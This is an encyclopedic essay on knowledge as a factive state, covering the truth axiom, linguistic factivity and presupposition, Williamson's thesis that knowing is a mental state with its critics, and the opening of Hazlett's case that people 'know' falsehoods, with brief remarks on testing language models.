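# Knowledge as a factive mental state, and how machines are tested on it

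## What it means to call knowledge factive

To call knowledge factive is to say that nobody can know something false. If Mara knows that it is raining, then it is raining. Belief is not factive, since Mara can believe that it is raining when it is not. Hannon reports in *Knowledge, Concept of* that "know" is one of the ten most common verbs in English and that linguists find an equivalent for it in every human language. Philosophers have long treated factivity as one of the safest claims about knowledge. More recently, researchers have used it to test whether language models, AI systems that are trained on text and answer prompts in words, can tell knowing from believing.

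### Propositions, belief and the truth axiom

The claim that knowledge is factive concerns knowing that something is so, rather than knowing how to ride a bicycle or knowing a neighbour. Philosophers call this propositional knowledge because its object is a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses and can be true or false. Beliefs also have propositions as their objects, so Mara may know the same thing that her brother, who has guessed, only believes.

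Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, abbreviates "the agent knows that p" as Kp and "the agent believes that p" as Bp. The truth axiom is then

Kp → p

or, in words, if the agent knows that p, then p. Medieval philosophers already worked with this principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), and the modern treatment builds on Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Logicians do not adopt the counterpart for belief, Bp → p, because an agent who satisfied it would never be wrong about anything.

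The same entry gives the example of Zoe, who cannot see into a yard but has sharp hearing. The yard contains a hen that clucks all the time and no dog, but if there were a dog, it would never bark. Zoe's information therefore leaves two possibilities, a hen alone or a hen with a silent dog. Both include a hen, so on this model she knows that there is a hen, but she does not know whether there is a dog, because only one possibility includes one. The truth axiom holds because Zoe can never rule out the actual situation, since no information could distinguish it from itself. Whatever is true in every possibility she cannot rule out is therefore true in fact. Zoe's beliefs, by contrast, can exclude the actual situation. If the clucking came from a loudspeaker, every situation that fitted her beliefs would contain a hen, and the real yard would not be one of those situations.

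The axiom leaves open what else knowledge requires, and whether knowing is itself a state of mind, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues. Truth is necessary for knowledge, but Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that even a true belief held for good reasons may not be knowledge. *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of what is now called a Gettier case. James takes a perfect robot dog for a real one and concludes that there is a dog in the field. A real dog happens to be hiding a few feet away. His belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, so he does not know it.

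### Knowing something does not make it necessary

English speakers often state the axiom as "if you know that p, then p must be true", and the "must" can lead to a mistaken argument, which Swartz (1993) sets out in *'The' Modal Fallacy*. The argument is that if p must be true, then p cannot be false, and whatever cannot be false is necessarily true. People could then know only necessary truths, such as those of logic and mathematics, and everything else, including the weather, would be a matter of opinion.

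The error lies in how much of the sentence the "must" governs. Writing □ for "necessarily", the correct reading is

□(Kp → p)

while the argument needs

Kp → □p

Suppose that Mara looks out of the window and knows that it is raining. Because knowledge is factive, there is no possible situation in which she knows this and it is dry. It could still have stayed dry, in which case she would not have known that it was raining. If we infer from her knowledge that it had to rain, we commit what philosophers call a scope fallacy. They have recognized this mistake for centuries. Plantinga (1986), in *On Ockham's Way Out*, credits Thomas Aquinas with pointing it out in the argument that human acts are unavoidable because God knows of them in advance.

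A sceptical argument relies on the same ambiguity. According to this argument, if you really know something, you cannot be mistaken. But some mistake is always possible, since your eyesight may be poor or your informant may have lied, so you never know anything. Swartz answers that nobody can both know that p and be mistaken in believing it. It does not follow that someone who knows that p could not have been mistaken, so factivity requires truth but not infallibility.

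### Entailment and presupposition

Linguists call words "factive" in two different senses. The older one dates from 1970, when Kiparsky and Kiparsky, in *Fact*, sorted English expressions that take a "that" clause. They classed "regret", "resent" and "be aware" as factive, and "suppose", "claim" and "believe" as non-factive. A speaker who says "I regret that it is raining" takes the rain for granted and comments on it, while one who says "I suppose that it is raining" does not take it for granted. Linguists call what a speaker takes for granted in this way a presupposition, and Kiparsky and Kiparsky defined factive expressions as those whose speaker presupposes that the "that" clause is true.

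They found that grammar mostly follows the same distinction. "I regret the fact that it is raining" is good English, but "I suppose the fact that it is raining" is not. They note in a footnote that "know", the philosophers' favourite example, is an exception. It has the meaning of a factive verb but the grammar of a non-factive one, since "I know the fact that John is here" is not good English.

The newer meaning adds entailment. A sentence entails a proposition when the proposition is true in every possible situation in which the sentence is true. In *Are there factive predicates?*, the linguists Degen and Tonhauser compare the two definitions. On the first, speakers presuppose the complement of a factive verb, and the second also requires the sentence to entail that complement. "Make clear", which Kiparsky and Kiparsky listed as factive, meets only the first definition. One can say without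 contradiction that Joan made clear that the groom was unreliable, and that she was wrong, because he is very reliable. The truth axiom concerns only entailment, so a philosopher can call knowledge factive without taking any view about presupposition.

To test whether a verb carries a presupposition, linguists negate a sentence containing the verb, turn it into a question or place it in an "if" clause. A presupposition normally survives these changes, a behavior linguists call projection.

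| Form | With "knows" | Is it raining? | With "thinks" | Is it raining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Mara knows that it is raining. | Yes | Mara thinks that it is raining. | Open |
| Denial | Mara doesn't know that it is raining. | Normally yes | Mara doesn't think that it is raining. | Open |
| Question | Does Mara know that it is raining? | Normally yes | Does Mara think that it is raining? | Open |
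| Conditional | If Mara knows that it is raining, she will take an umbrella. | Normally yes | If Mara thinks that it is raining, she will take an umbrella. | Open |

The "yes" in the first row is an entailment, so the speaker cannot take it back without retracting the sentence, as they can in the other three rows. "Mara doesn't know that it is raining, because it isn't" is slightly awkward but consistent. Some denials do not even suggest that the complement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) quotes the American general Dan McNeill, who told reporters in 2008, "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive", and added that he did not know whether Omar was dead either. If McNeill had been presupposing that Omar was alive, he would have been claiming not to know something he was treating as settled, so his listeners could infer that he wasn't presupposing it.

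Linguists call an expression veridical when a plain affirmative sentence containing it entails the complement. Both "knows" and "is right" are veridical. If Mara is right that it is raining, then it is raining. But the question "Is Mara right that it is raining?" does not imply that it is raining, whereas "Does Mara know that it is raining?" normally does. A test that uses only affirmative sentences can therefore show whether someone grasps the entailment, but not whether they distinguish "knows" from "is right".

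### Other factive attitudes

Knowing is one of several factive attitudes. Someone can see that the door is open only if it is open. If it is closed, they can at most seem to see that it is open. Remembering that one paid the bill, realising that one is late and discovering that the money has gone all appear to work the same way, and most lists of factive attitudes also include "regretting that".

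However, linguists often disagree about which verbs belong on the lists. Kiparsky and Kiparsky themselves held that "remember" could be used with or without the presupposition. Degen and Tonhauser give a counterexample for "regret", taken from the linguist Ewan Klein. If Oedipus wounds a stranger on the road and wrongly thinks he has killed him, it seems that Oedipus can still regret killing the man. Some linguists conclude that to regret something, a person only has to believe it is true. Others keep "regret" on the list and argue that its use here describes the situation from Oedipus's point of view.

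Degen and Tonhauser then measured how strongly 20 such expressions project. They asked people to imagine overhearing questions at a party, such as "Did Sandra discover that Julian dances salsa?", and to mark on a slider from 0 to 1 whether the speaker was certain that Julian dances salsa. Among the 266 people whose answers they analysed, "see" averaged 0.81 and "discover" 0.78, while "know" and "be annoyed" scored highest. "Inform", "hear" and "acknowledge", which linguists do not usually class as strictly factive, scored at least as high as "discover" or "reveal". Degen and Tonhauser found no point on the scale that separated factive verbs from the rest. This counts against the idea that factive verbs form a tidy class, but it casts much less doubt on "know", because it scored near the top.

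### The ordinary evidence for the truth condition

The main reason to accept the truth axiom is the way people talk. People often say "She believes it, but it is false", whereas "She knows it, but it is false" sounds like a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 US presidential election, because she didn't win it. A friend who said of a confident supporter on the eve of the vote, "He knows she'll win", would afterwards say that the supporter only thought he knew. It would be strange to insist that he had known it and that it had turned out false. People do sometimes say "I knew she would win" of a candidate who lost. The philosopher Allan Hazlett takes this usage at face value, but most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) treat it as exaggeration.

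"Know" does more than suggest truth, because a speaker can withdraw a suggestion without contradiction. "The knave stole most of the tarts" suggests that he left some, yet the speaker can add, "in fact, he stole them all". But it is contradictory to say, "Mara knows that it is raining; in fact, it isn't".

"Mara knows that it is raining, but it is not raining" is no easier to suppose than to assert, as one would expect if its two halves conflict. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is also absurd to assert, because the speaker undercuts herself, but it could well be true, and anyone can easily suppose that it is raining and that they do not believe it. So the oddity of the sentence about Mara does not seem to come only from a speaker undercutting herself.

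Experiments support the axiom less clearly than these examples do. Degen and Tonhauser asked people how contradictory they found remarks such as "Melissa knows that Danny ate the last cupcake, but he didn't". "Know" was among the expressions with the highest ratings, but it scored lower than outright contradictions like "Madison laughed loudly and she didn't laugh". If entailment requires a rating as high as those contradictions received, none of the 20 expressions entails its complement. That standard seems too strict, because "is right" also failed it, and it is hard to see how Melissa could be right that Danny ate the cupcake if he didn't. The results also depend on how the question is asked. When people were told that it is true that Melissa knows that Danny ate the cupcake, and were asked to answer yes or no to whether it follows that he did, they treated "know" much like the clear entailments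 included for comparison. When people answered on a sliding scale instead, "know" again scored somewhat lower.

### Understanding "know" and having knowledge

Someone who understands the word "know" can infer that it is raining from "Mara knows that it is raining", but will not infer it from "Mara thinks that it is raining". This requires understanding the two verbs, but not knowing anything about the weather where Mara lives. Having knowledge does not seem to require understanding the word, since a dog may well know that there is food in its bowl without having a verb for knowing.

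Whether a language model knows anything is a hard question. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that reliable answers don't settle it. A model that reliably names Paris as the capital of France seems to know that fact, and therefore to believe it if knowing involves believing, but it may only carry the information. People learn things from dictionaries and from animal tracks in the snow without supposing that the dictionary or the snow knows them. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are instead defective when they predict the text badly. Further training that rewards truthful answers could make truth a standard for those states, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that a model trained this way can have beliefs.

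A model can answer questions about Mara correctly or incorrectly whether or not any of its own states amounts to knowledge, because the right answers depend on what "knows" and "thinks" mean.

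## Williamson's argument that knowing is a state of mind

Most philosophers explain the factivity of knowledge by dividing knowledge into parts. When Mara knows that it is raining, her belief is in her mind, the rain is outside it, and some further condition excludes lucky guesses. On this standard view, her state of mind is believing, and we call it knowing when it is raining and the further condition is met.

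Timothy Williamson rejects the division. He holds that knowing is as much a state of mind as believing, hoping or being in pain, even though a person can know something only if the world outside them is a certain way. He defended this view in a 1995 article, "Is Knowing a State of Mind?", and reworked it for his 2000 book *Knowledge and Its Limits*, whose first chapter is titled "A State of Mind".

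The idea strikes some people as absurd and others as obvious. In his retrospective essay *Where Did It Come From?* (2022), Williamson recalls a talk he gave at the University of New Mexico in 1994. One philosopher said he would give up philosophy if he thought Williamson was right that nobody can analyse knowledge. A professor of English literature wondered why anyone needed a paper on such an easy question, since knowing was of course a mental state.

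### The thesis

Williamson's thesis is that for every proposition p there is a mental state S such that a person is in S if and only if they know p. Believing that it is raining is not such a state, because Mara could believe it without knowing it. Williamson holds that the state is knowing itself. This is a stronger claim than that knowledge has something mental in it, which everyone can accept if knowing involves believing.

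Suppose Mara's brother guesses that it is raining and happens to be right. He believes truly that it is raining, but Williamson denies that believing truly is a mental state. Believing is a mental state, but whether the brother's belief is true depends on the weather. It can seem odd that believing truly is not mental when knowing and believing both are, since everyone who knows something believes it truly, and everyone who believes something truly believes it. Williamson replies with an example from geometry. Being a triangle and being an equilateral triangle are both geometrical properties. Being a triangle whose sides look equally long to the naked eye is not, because it depends on human eyesight. Yet every equilateral triangle has that property, and everything that has it is a triangle.

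The thesis also conflicts with the usual approach to defining knowledge. Since Gettier, philosophers have tried to say what must be added to true belief to make it knowledge, and others have kept finding counterexamples. Williamson thinks this search was misguided. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can say, without mentioning red, what else makes a coloured thing red. Knowledge may likewise require truth and belief without being a combination of them and something else. He proposes to explain belief in terms of knowledge instead, so that to believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it. A person who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella, as they would if they knew.

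However, the failure to define knowledge does little to show that knowing is a mental state. Smith, in *The Cost of Treating Knowledge as a Mental State*, points out that one can doubt that knowledge has a definition and also deny that it is a mental state. To deny that it is, one only has to hold that two people in the same mental state might know different things because they live in different worlds. Williamson himself says that philosophers have had no more success in defining "cause" than in defining "know", yet nobody concludes from this that causing is a state of mind.

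### The argument in steps

Williamson argues that we should start by counting knowing as a mental state, and that none of the reasons for changing our minds is good enough. He does not claim to have proved that knowing is a mental state.

1. People learn what a mental state is from examples, such as believing, wanting and fearing.
2. Knowing, remembering and other factive attitudes closely resemble these examples.
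3. We should therefore presume that they are mental states too, unless a good theory gives us a reason not to.
4. People cannot always tell whether they know something, but they cannot always tell what they hope or believe either.
5. Whether a person knows something depends partly on the world outside them, but so does what they believe.
6. Knowledge helps to explain what people do, and sometimes explains it better than true belief does.
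7. None of these supposed differences disqualifies knowing, so the presumption stands.

He admits that the list of differences may be incomplete.

The argument depends heavily on how strong the presumption is. Williamson writes that it would be strange if there were a mental state of fearing but none of regretting, or of imagining but none of remembering. Some linguists deny that regretting is factive, and if they are right, the standard view can count it as mental. Remembering is a better example, since almost everyone agrees that it is both factive and mental. But a defender of the standard view can divide remembering too, into an apparent memory and the past event that caused it.

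### Can people tell whether they know?

Many people assume that we can always tell what mental state we are in. Williamson's version of this assumption, which he calls transparency, is that whenever someone is alert and has the relevant concepts, they are in a position to know whether they are in a given mental state. If transparency is true, knowing is not a mental state. For example, on the night of Abraham Lincoln's assassination, a well-informed citizen who has not heard the news no longer knows that Lincoln is president, because Lincoln is dead. But he reasonably believes that he knows it, and nothing available to him could reveal that he does not.

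Williamson answers that transparency fails even for states that everyone accepts as mental. A man who thinks he does not care who wins a match may be unable to tell that he is hoping for one side until he feels disappointed when it loses. It can be just as hard to tell whether one believes something. Someone who has joined a sect may think she believes that the world will end next year, until she notices that she is unwilling to cash in her pension. Even pain is a doubtful case, because a person full of self-pity may mistake an itch for a pain.

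One might object that these cases are unusual, whereas we regularly have to weigh the evidence for something, not just look inward, to find out whether we know it. Williamson replies that the same is true of rational belief, which his opponents usually accept as a mental state. We also have some access to our own knowledge in a way that other people do not. Mara can usually say whether she knows her neighbour's name without observing her own behaviour. This seems to me the most successful part of his defence, because the citizen's mistake about Lincoln differs only in degree from the sect member's mistake about her belief.

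Williamson also uses the failure of transparency to answer an old argument for scepticism. The sceptic says that someone with a true belief could have been in exactly the same mental state if the belief had been false. In that case they would not have known, so the sceptic concludes that they do not know now. Williamson accepts that people in exactly the same mental state have the same knowledge, but he denies that the deceived person is in the same mental state. The sceptic has shown only that the deceived person cannot tell the difference, and people can be in different mental states without being able to tell.

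### Is the mind inside the head?

A more serious objection comes from internalism about the mind. Internalists hold that the physical state of a person's body and brain fixes their mental states, so two people who are physically alike on the inside are also mentally alike. Imagine that Mara has an exact physical double. It is raining outside Mara's window. It is dry outside the double's window, but hoaxers are spraying the glass with water. Mara knows that it is raining, and her double does not. If internalism is true, the two are in the same mental states, so knowing cannot be one of them. Williamson accepts this reasoning but rejects internalism.

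Many philosophers had already given up the view that mental states depend only on what is inside a person, for a different reason involving the contents of beliefs. Williamson imagines a world without tigers, where people use the word "tigers" for another species that looks just like them. He has an exact physical double there. Each of them says "There are tigers", and each is right about the animals around him. If the double believed that there were tigers, he would be wrong, since his world has none. So his belief must be about the other species, and the two men have different beliefs even though they are physically alike. Philosophers call this content externalism, the view that the content of a belief depends partly on what is outside the believer.

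Williamson describes his own view as a second wave of the same revolution. In the tiger example, the attitude is belief throughout and only its content changes. In the hoax, Mara and her double both think that it is raining, but one knows it and the other merely believes it. Williamson concedes that content externalism does not entail his view. But he thinks that the only reason to keep attitudes inside the head would be a general internalism, and that content externalism has already refuted that internalism. He adds that many leaders of the first wave refused to join the second.

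The parallel removes an objection, but it does not explain how knowing differs mentally from merely believing. Li (2021), in *Accidentally True Beliefs and the Williamsonian Mental State of Knowing*, illustrates the problem with a well-known example. One driver sees a barn in ordinary countryside and knows that it is a barn. Another sees a real barn in a district that, unknown to him, is full of fake ones. Williamson holds that the second driver does not know he is looking at a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. The two beliefs in the tiger example are about different animals, but both drivers are thinking about real barns, so content externalism cannot explain why their states of mind differ. Li suggests that Williamson may need the more radical idea that the mind extends into its surroundings.

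### Fricker's alternative

Elizabeth Fricker replied directly to Williamson in *Is knowing a state of mind?* (2009). According to Smith, she holds that we can accept externalism about contents but reject it about knowing, and that this combination is perfectly stable. Williamson discusses her earlier suggestion that the mental part of knowing is rational belief. Knowing would then add only favourable circumstances to rational belief, and nothing mental.

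Williamson tests the suggestion with a lottery. A woman believes that her ticket will lose, solely because its chance of winning is one in a million. She does not know this, and if she had known it, she would not have bought the ticket. If knowing is rational belief plus favourable circumstances, then for any rational belief there should be some possible situation in which a person in the same mental state has knowledge. But nobody who relies only on the odds knows that their ticket will lose. The woman's belief would therefore be irrational, which seems wrong. Fricker could avoid this result by calling a belief rational only if it is of a kind that could amount to knowledge, but then she would be using knowledge to explain rationality.

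Williamson has a simpler argument against treating true belief as the mental part of knowing. Someone may correctly believe that garlic is healthy, but for reasons so confused that nobody who reasoned that way could know it. The confusion is in the person's mind, so no change in external circumstances alone would turn this belief into knowledge.

These arguments are a problem for anyone who tries to identify the mental part of knowing. They do not refute the view that knowledge depends on both mind and world, if it is held without separating their contributions. Smith cites Fricker in support of this position.

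### Smith on minds that change from far away

Williamson says that nothing motivates stopping at content externalism, but Smith offers a motive. He considers switching, his term for a change in someone's state of mind that does not come from any change inside their body. Most people find it strange that this could happen. Content externalists have to allow it, but only in limited forms, and Smith compares these with what follows if knowing is a mental state.

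| View | Example of what causes a switch | Speed | Place | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs depend on the natural substances around us | Moving to a planet where another liquid passes for water | Slow | In one's surroundings | Rare |
| Beliefs depend on how one's community uses words | Moving from America to Britain, where "chicory" means a different plant | Slow | In one's surroundings | Common |
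| Thoughts about "that apple" depend on the apple | Someone secretly swapping the apple for a lookalike | Fast | In one's surroundings | Rare |
| Seeing differs mentally from an illusion of seeing | A hologram replacing the cube one is looking at | Fast | In one's surroundings | Rare |
| Knowing is a mental state | Someone repainting a shop while one is abroad | Fast | Anywhere | Common |

In the last example, Smith knows that his fishmonger has a blue shopfront. While he is overseas, the owner paints it red. On Williamson's view, Smith's state of mind changes at that moment, although he will go on believing that the shop is blue until he gets home. Such changes happen all the time. For example, Smith stops knowing that his bin is on the kerb when his neighbour wheels it in. When Lincoln died, millions of people around the world would have stopped knowing that he was alive, and their state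 of mind would have changed without their noticing.

Smith also describes a stranger consequence. Many philosophers, including Williamson, are attracted to the idea that knowledge requires safety, meaning that one could not easily have been wrong. Suppose that Smith shaves his head on a whim at ten o'clock, and that the whim could easily have come to him at 9:40. At 9:40 his friends still believe truly that he has a full head of hair, but they could easily have been wrong, so they no longer know it. If knowing is a mental state, he seems to have changed their mental states twenty minutes before he acted. Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety in such cases, which avoids this consequence.

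A defender of Williamson can say that nothing mysterious travels from the shop to the traveller. A woman becomes a widow the moment her husband dies, however far away he is, and no physical law forbids it. Smith himself says that the switches need not involve action at a distance if we stop thinking of them as events inside the body. But the comparison with widowhood supports the critic at least as much. Being a widow is a real condition, but nobody calls it a state of mind, because it depends on another person. Smith does not claim to have refuted the thesis, but he has shown that it is much harder to accept than content externalism, and I think this is the strongest reason to hesitate over it.

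### Factive mental state operators

Williamson also gives a positive account of knowing. He starts from the words that express factive attitudes, which he calls factive mental state operators. To qualify, an expression must behave like a verb and meet five conditions.

1. It typically takes a living thing as its subject and a "that" clause as its object, as in "Mara knows that it is raining".
2. It entails the "that" clause and does not merely presuppose it. "Guess" fails, because "I guessed incorrectly that he was guilty" makes sense.
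3. It describes a state rather than a process. We can say "She is proving that there are infinitely many primes", but not "She is knowing that there are infinitely many primes".
4. It ascribes an attitude to a proposition, which the subject must therefore understand. A person with no concept of chess can see Olga playing chess, but cannot see that Olga is playing chess.
5. Its meaning is not built up from the meanings of simpler parts. An invented verb that meant "believe truly" would fail.

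The last condition concerns meaning, so an operator can consist of more than one word. "She could feel that the bone was broken" entails that the bone was broken, whereas "She felt that the bone was broken" does not. If "could feel" meant "had the ability to feel", the first sentence would not entail anything about the bone. Williamson concludes that the two words have fused into a single operator, meaning roughly that she knew by touch.

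He then proposes that "know" is the most general of these operators. If Φ is any factive mental state operator, "S Φs that A" entails "S knows that A". Anyone who sees that it is raining knows that it is raining, and anyone who remembers that it was raining knows that it was. Williamson compares knowing with being coloured. A coloured thing always has a specific colour, such as red or green, and someone who knows something always knows it in a specific way, such as by seeing or remembering it.

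These principles are enough to fix the meaning of "know" up to logical equivalence. Suppose that another verb, "schnow", is also a factive mental state operator, and that every such operator entails it. Since "know" is such an operator, whoever knows that A schnows that A. Since "schnow" is such an operator and every such operator entails "know", whoever schnows that A knows that A. The two verbs therefore apply in the same cases. For Williamson, to have the concept of knowing, ordinary speakers must be disposed to reason in accordance with these principles, but they need not be able to state them, much as people can use "is the same as" correctly without having heard of the logical laws of identity.

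Without the condition about simpler parts, "believe truly" would qualify, and everyone with a true belief would count as having knowledge. But anyone who thinks that "know" itself has a complex meaning can therefore reject the account. Williamson assumes that its meaning is not complex, based on his case against definitions.

### Seeing without knowing

A single example of someone who sees or remembers that something is so without knowing it would refute the claim that knowing is the most general factive state. Critics have offered several. Suppose that Mara looks out at the rain after a friend has convinced her, wrongly, that she has taken a drug that makes people hallucinate rain. She decides not to trust her eyes and gives up her belief that it is raining. Some philosophers say that she sees that it is raining but does not know it.

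Williamson distinguishes seeing that it is raining from seeing a situation in which it is raining. A child who has never heard of chess can see a situation in which Olga is playing chess, but cannot see that Olga is playing chess. Mara has the concept of rain but doesn't know that she is looking at rain, so he argues that she too sees only the situation. The distinction is real, but critics can fairly complain that he has no independent reason for applying it to Mara. He denies that she sees that it is raining because she doesn't know that it is, but the dispute is about whether seeing that it is raining requires knowing it.

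The driver among the fake barns is a harder case. His eyesight is fine, and he has no reason for doubt. Many people would say he can see that there is a barn in front of him. On Williamson's view, he does not know that there is a barn, so he cannot see that there is one either. Someone who finds this hard to accept can say, as some philosophers do, that the driver does know. That would remove the threat to the claim that seeing that something is so entails knowing it, but it would contradict Williamson's own verdict on the case.

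Philosophers still disagree about whether any counterexample works. Ranaee (2016), in *Non-Accidentally Factive Mental States*, rejects those proposed by Ernest Sosa and Baron Reed, arguing that they share a flaw, and offers a new counterexample, a primitive mental state that is factive but does not entail knowledge. Ask Zaar (2021), in *Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the most General Factive Mental State Been Disproved?*, finds two kinds of recent argument against Williamson unconvincing. Some critics describe factive mental states that are not cases of knowing, and others describe states that Williamson would have to count as knowing even though the person does not believe the proposition.

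Knowledge without belief would be awkward for Williamson but would not refute him. The usual example is a nervous examinee who writes that the battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. She thinks she is guessing, but she is drawing on a history lesson she has forgotten. Williamson thinks it unclear whether she knows the date and whether she believes it. She is hardly willing to rely on it, which counts against both her knowing it and her believing it.

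### The burglar

Even if knowing resembles accepted mental states in other ways, one might think that it adds nothing to belief in explaining what people do. When Mara takes an umbrella, her belief that it is raining seems enough to explain why, since she would have taken it even if she had been wrong about the rain.

In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson replies with the example of a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, although he risks discovery by staying so long. We could explain this by saying that when he entered he knew there was a diamond in the house, or only that he had a true belief that there was one. Williamson thinks the explanation in terms of knowledge is better. Suppose the burglar believed there was a diamond in the house only because someone had told him there was one under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. His belief that there was a diamond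 in the house was true, but he did not know it. On finding nothing under the bed, he would probably have given up his belief and left. A burglar who knows there is a diamond is less likely to lose his belief in this way, and so more likely to keep searching.

Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, state the claim in terms of probability. Let A be the action, here staying all night, and let K and B mean that the burglar knows or believes p, that there is a diamond in the house. Williamson needs

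Pr(A | K) > Pr(A | B and p and not K)

The burglar is more likely to stay if he knows than if he has a true belief that is not knowledge. The difference also has to be large for knowledge to be worth mentioning in the explanation.

A blog post, *Reply to Holmen on Williamson* (2009), questions whether knowledge is needed even here. It describes a duplicate of the burglar who is just as convinced and acts in exactly the same way, but whose belief is false because of a very improbable quantum event. The duplicate searches just as long without knowing. Williamson can accept this, since his claim is about what usually happens, and such rare events hardly affect the probabilities. But the case still suggests that knowledge was not what kept the burglar searching.

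Magnus and Cohen draw a more damaging objection from another of Williamson's examples. A man knocks at your door and you pretend to be out. He will take offence if he goes on believing that you are at home. Williamson thinks he is more likely to take offence if he knows you are in than if he merely believes it truly, because he may give up a belief that rests on a mistake when nobody answers. Magnus and Cohen agree that such beliefs are fragile, but they suggest comparing knowledge with true belief that will survive scrutiny. A man with that kind of belief will be just as offended as one who knows, and we can describe his belief without mentioning knowledge. His having such a belief may even predict his reaction better than his knowing does, since someone can know that you are in and then talk himself out of it.

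Magnus and Cohen argue that whatever makes the belief durable is already present when the man knocks. This is their answer to the objection that their explanation cheats by referring to whether the belief later survives. Kipper (2018), in *Acting on true belief*, also argues that the best explanation of the burglar's behaviour mentions only his beliefs. But he concedes that Williamson's explanation is better if we may use only facts that hold before the action. This concession is significant because we often have to predict what people will do without knowing what they will discover as they act.

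Knowledge can therefore be a good predictor of what people do, but this does not show that it is a state of mind. A genuine banknote is more likely to pass a bank's inspection than one that merely looks right at a glance, and its being genuine can explain why the bank accepted it. Yet whether a note is genuine depends on who printed it, and a perfect forgery could match it in every physical detail.

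### The recombination argument

Williamson also argues that knowing does not divide into an inner condition, which depends only on the person's body and brain, and an outer condition, which depends only on their surroundings. If it did, a person would know something whenever both conditions were met. Williamson looks for a case in which both are met and the person does not know.

In one of Williamson's examples in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, a woman hears from two people, here called Ann and Ben, that an election was rigged. It was rigged, but only one of her informants is trustworthy, and she trusts only one of them.

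| Case | Whom she trusts | Who is trustworthy | Does she know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's word | Ann | Ann | Yes |
| Ben's word | Ben | Ben | Yes |
| Mixed | Ann | Ben | No |

Her inner state in the mixed case is the same as when she knows on Ann's word, so she meets the inner condition. Her surroundings are the same as when she knows on Ben's word, so she also meets the outer condition. If knowing consisted of the two conditions together, she would know. But she doesn't know, because she has taken the word of someone untrustworthy and ignored the person who deserved her trust. Williamson concludes that knowing is "prime", his term for a state that is not a combination of an inner condition and an outer one.

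The reasoning is valid, but it rules out less than it may appear to. Suppose that key A fits lock A and key B fits lock B, but key A does not fit lock B. This shows that fitting is not a feature of the key added to a separate feature of the lock. Fitting could still involve nothing more than a key, a lock and the relation between their shapes.

Magnus and Cohen make this objection in detail. On many philosophers' accounts, to believe that tigers growl is to have a representation in one's head that is connected in the right way to tigers. The outer condition is about that very representation, so we cannot pair it with an inner state from another case. *The internal and external components of cognition* (2006) similarly argues that Williamson's arguments do not rule out that cognition consists of suitably connected inner and outer components. According to Magnus and Cohen, Williamson grants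 that his argument does not rule out accounts of this kind, but doubts that their inner components would help much in explaining what people do.

*Primeness internalism explanation*, a chapter in a collection on Williamson's work, goes further and argues that knowing is composite, partly in the mind and partly outside it. A person in a deep coma knows nothing, because their inner state is wrong, and nobody knows that all swans are white, because some swans are black. But the chapter also argues that knowing has a distinctive role in causing behaviour. If this is right, someone can accept much of what Williamson says about the burglar and still think that knowledge is composite.

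In 2005, the philosopher Adam Leite similarly argued against Williamson that neither the lack of a definition, nor the recombination argument, nor the difficulty of naming the inner part of knowledge shows that knowing is purely mental.

### Accepting factivity without the thesis

None of these objections counts against the truth axiom, Kp → p (if someone knows that p, then p is true). Williamson and his critics all accept it but explain it differently. On the standard view, truth is one of the conditions that make up knowledge, so the axiom follows immediately. Williamson holds that knowing is a state a person can be in only if p is true, and he denies that it is made up of separate conditions.

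Factivity is not enough to make something a mental state, even on Williamson's own view. Nobody can believe truly that it is raining unless it is raining, so believing truly is factive, as knowing is, but he denies that it is a mental state. His thesis therefore needs further premises, and *Oxford Realism* reconstructs one way of supplying them. In this reconstruction, knowing guarantees that a person is not wrong, and such a guarantee must make a difference to the person's own point of view, so knowing is at least partly mental. If it were only partly mental, we could construct it from a mental element and something else. But we cannot construct knowing from elements, so it is wholly mental.

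A defender of the standard view can resist at two points. First, the citizen who has not heard about Lincoln seems to have the same point of view as before the assassination, so it is far from clear that the guarantee must make a difference there. Second, the key and lock example suggests that something can depend on two things without being wholly a matter of either. Some accounts of knowledge fit neither side. The philosopher John Hyman, for example, treats knowing a fact as an ability to be guided by it in what one does and thinks. This also makes knowledge factive, since no one can be guided by a fact that does not exist.

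For the same reason, someone can understand "know" without having a view on Williamson's thesis. Williamson and Fricker would both infer from "Mara knows that it is raining" that it is raining, so a language model can draw this inference without being committed to his thesis. Williamson also allows that young children, animals and perhaps robots with artificial intelligence can know things. His evidence that knowing is mental now includes psychological research suggesting that people attribute knowledge before they learn to attribute belief.

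One can accept the truth axiom and reject Williamson's thesis, but the thesis requires the axiom, because he defines knowing as a state that people can have only towards truths. If people can know falsehoods, as Hazlett thinks ordinary speech suggests, then the state Williamson describes is not the one that "know" ordinarily ascribes.

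## Hazlett's case that people can "know" falsehoods, and the replies

People do not always talk as the truth axiom predicts. In *The Myth of Factive Verbs* (2010), the philosopher Allan Hazlett discussed sentences in which speakers seem comfortable saying that someone knew something false. He concluded that the ordinary verb "know" is not factive. Turri observes in *Mythology of the Factive* (2011) that philosophers had disputed whether knowledge requires justification, and even whether it requires belief, but not whether it requires truth.

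### Hazlett's examples

In the best-known example, slightly adapted from a 2005 article in *National Geographic*, everyone knew that stress caused ulcers before two Australian doctors proved in the early 1980s that bacteria cause them. Few readers find "knew" odd, although the rest of the sentence makes clear that the belief was false. In another example, from the film *Titanic*, a character explains that the captain expects to have time to turn after seeing anything big enough to sink the ship, but that the ship is too big and its rudder too small. The character concludes, "Everything he knows is wrong."

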